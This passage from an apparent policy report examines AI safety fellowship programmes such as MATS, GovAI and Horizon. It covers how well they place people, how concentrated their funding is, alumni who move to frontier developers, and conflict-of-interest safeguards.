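| Governance research | GovAI | Research AI policy for three months | At least 118 fellows | Placements |

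#### Technical research

MATS's *We build the field of AI safety* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and MATS made about 120 offers. Fellows received housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced that MATS was moving to three programmes a year. If each takes 120 people, that makes 360 a year in a field that employs only a few thousand.

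The best case for MATS is Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo, told MATS that it "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme, because the founders got to know each other's work there. Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Other alumni work at the UK AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project, and about 10 percent of alumni have founded an organisation working on AI safety.

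#### Government and governance

TechCongress and Horizon place experts in the government offices that write and carry out laws. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office as a TechCongress fellow in 2017 and stayed on as an adviser. Such placements help because a congressional office that can't judge a technical claim usually has to ask a lobbyist. State evaluators need experts too.

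GovAI's fellows write research papers, and many move on to think tanks, governments or developers. Its researchers also produce proposals and criticism. Jonas Schuett of GovAI co-wrote the scheme for coordinated pausing, and the organisation published Williams and Freund's analysis of Anthropic's rewritten policy.

#### Do fellowships change careers?

The fellowship programmes in the table count placements, and none appears to have published a comparison of its alumni with similar people who did not take part. Roughly a fifth of alumni have done more than one AI fellowship, so adding up the programmes' totals counts some people more than once.

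In its analysis of a 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond and that their opinions of what helped them are not a controlled estimate of the programme's effect. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So contacts and credentials seem to matter at least as much as training. They could still be valuable if they help employers find good people, but much less so if fellows only took jobs that equally good applicants would have got.

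If 79 percent of a class of 120 go on to work in AI safety (95 people), but 60 percent of the applicants who narrowly missed a place do so too, the programme has added only about 23 people (120 × 0.19). MATS could estimate the real number with little extra work, because it already ranks its applicants. It could track the careers of those just above and just below the cut-off, or choose by lottery among candidates whom mentors rate equally. Either method would measure only the effect on careers. Nobody has measured that effect, or whether having more safety researchers makes a developer keep its promises.

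### Shared funders and narrow circles

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded MATS, Horizon, GovAI and CSET. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker, led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, so Williams and Freund were judging the work of a man who had helped to build one of their organisation's main funders. They criticised the rewrite in detail, and nothing suggests that the connection influenced them. But a reader who didn't know about the shared funding could mistake several organisations with the same donor for independent sources of support.

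Few other donors were interested in AI risk when these organisations began, so relying on one donor was often the only way to set them up. This common defence is less convincing now that presidents and prime ministers pay attention to the subject. A fund with several donors would also protect the organisations themselves. If one donor supplies 70 percent of an institute's budget and loses interest, the institute may be unable to pay its staff, and a conflict-of-interest policy would not prevent that.

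#### When alumni join the developers

Fellows may also go to work for the companies they might otherwise have helped keep in check. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a report on a 2024 survey, lists three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, including two on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model. Perhaps one in 20 alumni of the main fellowships works for a frontier developer outside its safety teams, though nobody has counted carefully. Many more join the safety teams.

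A researcher who takes a job at a developer isn't necessarily a loss, because safety teams need good researchers and an employee who recognises a broken promise can report it. Evaluation labs and state agencies are in greater danger, because they lose experienced staff to employers that can pay far more. MATS has begun to offer residencies that pay senior researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year for up to two years, which gives some of them an alternative. But many MATS mentors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so future auditors may learn the companies' view of the evidence before any other.

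#### Whose views the experts bring

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Horizon fellows, supported by Open Philanthropy, were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for congressional committees. Critics said the network drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. House ethics rules forbid giving fellows duties that benefit their sponsor. These rules can stop a fellow from lobbying for a grant, but they can do little about advisers who sincerely share the same assumptions.

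The criticism that this work is speculative has weakened since AI agents began attacking real organisations. Lack of variety is still a problem, because people who attended the same programmes may overlook the same things, as RAND's analysts did. MATS has offices in Berkeley, London and Washington, and an institute staffed entirely from those cities would have trouble persuading the Chinese government that its technical standards were neutral.

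CSET already publishes a list of its donors, and METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. Wallsten would add two more safeguards, fixed rules on conflicts of interest and reviews by outsiders who have no stake in the institute's survival. Congressional offices could also draw advisers from several programmes with different funders and ask each adviser to disclose who pays them. For an organisation that monitors public promises, the best safeguard is to publish the old wording beside the new, so that readers who distrust its donors can check the comparison themselves.
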